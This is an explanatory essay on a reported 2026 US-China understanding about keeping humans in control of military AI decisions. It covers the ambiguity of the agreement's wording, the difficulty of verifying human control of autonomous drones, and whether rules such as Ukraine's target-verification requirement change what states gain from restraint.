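Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, outlined plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they had still not settled the details of the incident channel, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports.

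The day after that meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

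The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three descriptions of the agreement that Bessent gave in one interview. The three versions he described would have very different effects.

| Bessent's description | Could a drone choose and attack its own targets? | Could a president order a war in which machines approve every strike? |
|---|---|---|
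| People are always involved in any military decision that AI makes | No, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | No, unless ordering the war counts as involvement |
| AI may not be autonomous in major military actions | Yes, if the attack is not "major" | Probably not |
| No major operation begins without a person's involvement | Yes | Yes |

Under the third description, the American campaign against Iran could have complied even if no officer had reviewed any of its 13,000 targets, because a president ordered it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could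 come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in AI, which suggests that he did not expect the agreement to put the country at much of a disadvantage. Both leaders already have strong personal reasons to decide for themselves whether to start a war. Whether either would accept slower weapons once a war had begun is a harder question, and Bessent's description of the agreement does not clearly settle it.

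The incident channel could be useful even without an agreed definition of human control. If an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. Horowitz suggests a related agreement on autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents at sea. Such measures require little of governments and can reduce the fear that leads them to automate because they expect a rival to do so. But a government would have to believe what it heard over the channel, and the other side could call a deliberate attack an accident.

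### Checking who controls a weapon

Inspectors of AI have no equivalent of the neutron measurements that Fujimoto and Benz describe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how AI models produce their answers internally, but can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

Even a perfect method of reading the software would not be enough to verify human control, which also depends on the people around the machine. An inspector might understand every line of a drone's code and still not know whether the officer who approves its targets has ten minutes or ten seconds to review each one, or whether her superiors would punish her for refusing.

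Because software is easy to change, even a thorough inspection soon goes out of date. Suppose an army has secretly modified 50 of its 1,000 drones so that they can attack without approval. An inspector who examines 50 drones at random has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one modified drone. But if the army can update all its drones by radio in an hour, it can show the inspector 1,000 drones that require approval and remove that requirement from all of them later the same morning. By contrast, secretly rebuilding a destroyed missile force would take months or years, giving a rival time to notice and respond.

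Inspectors could look for equipment that is harder to change, such as a radio receiver. A treaty could require long-range attack drones to carry one, which the V2U appears to lack. This would rule out some weapons that nobody can recall, but a receiver does not prove that anyone is using it, and it would be of little use under heavy jamming.

Observers can sometimes learn more after a battle if they know how many officers reviewed the strikes and for how long. Armies rarely publish this, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. An army could keep hard-to-alter records of each approval and let others examine them later. But it would be reluctant to show an enemy how it chooses targets, and the enemy would wonder whether the records were complete.

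Allies could check much more about each other than enemies can, because armies that fight together already share plans, equipment and some secrets. A country could refuse to share intelligence with an ally unless its officers could inspect the ally's approval records. This makes human control easier to enforce within an alliance than between rivals, but rivals would need verification most under the proposal that adversaries demand human control of each other.

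### Whether rules change what counts as success

An alliance can also give a state a reason to keep a rule that its enemy could never enforce. LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the states in Geneva that supported or were open to a protocol on autonomous weapons. Ukraine took this position even though it is fighting a country that has probably used such weapons. In August 2026, its own rules still required people to verify targets. If a simple version of the sceptics' argument were right, Ukraine would have been among the first states to reject limits.

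But Ukraine depends on foreign money, weapons and intelligence, and many of its supporters want human control. Keeping the rule may therefore help it in the war, even if it makes some attacks slower. This is partly what defenders of rules predict, since other governments' standards have changed which choice benefits Ukraine. It is also consistent with the sceptics' view, because restraint became less of a disadvantage for Ukraine once breaking the rule threatened its foreign support. A better test would be whether Ukraine kept its rule if that support ended.

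The comparison also depends on whether Ukraine is keeping its rule, which Beskrestnov's remark about testing puts in doubt. If Russia is likely to block a ban, a government can publicly support it without expecting to have to obey it soon.

Research on nuclear weapons gives another reason to doubt that disapproval alone would prevent the use of uncontrolled drones. Some scholars think a taboo has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined attack on a terrorist laboratory. Support for using nuclear weapons rose substantially when participants read that they were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the laboratory. Voters may similarly disapprove of uncontrolled drones until they hear that the drones would win.

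A survey can't reproduce everything that makes a norm effective. Its participants didn't have to consider how allies, soldiers and later governments would react, as leaders do. The norm against conquest may have worked largely because powerful states punished those who broke it. No comparable group of states has yet threatened to punish an army for removing human control. The United States and Russia could make such a threat credible, but both opposed binding rules in Geneva.
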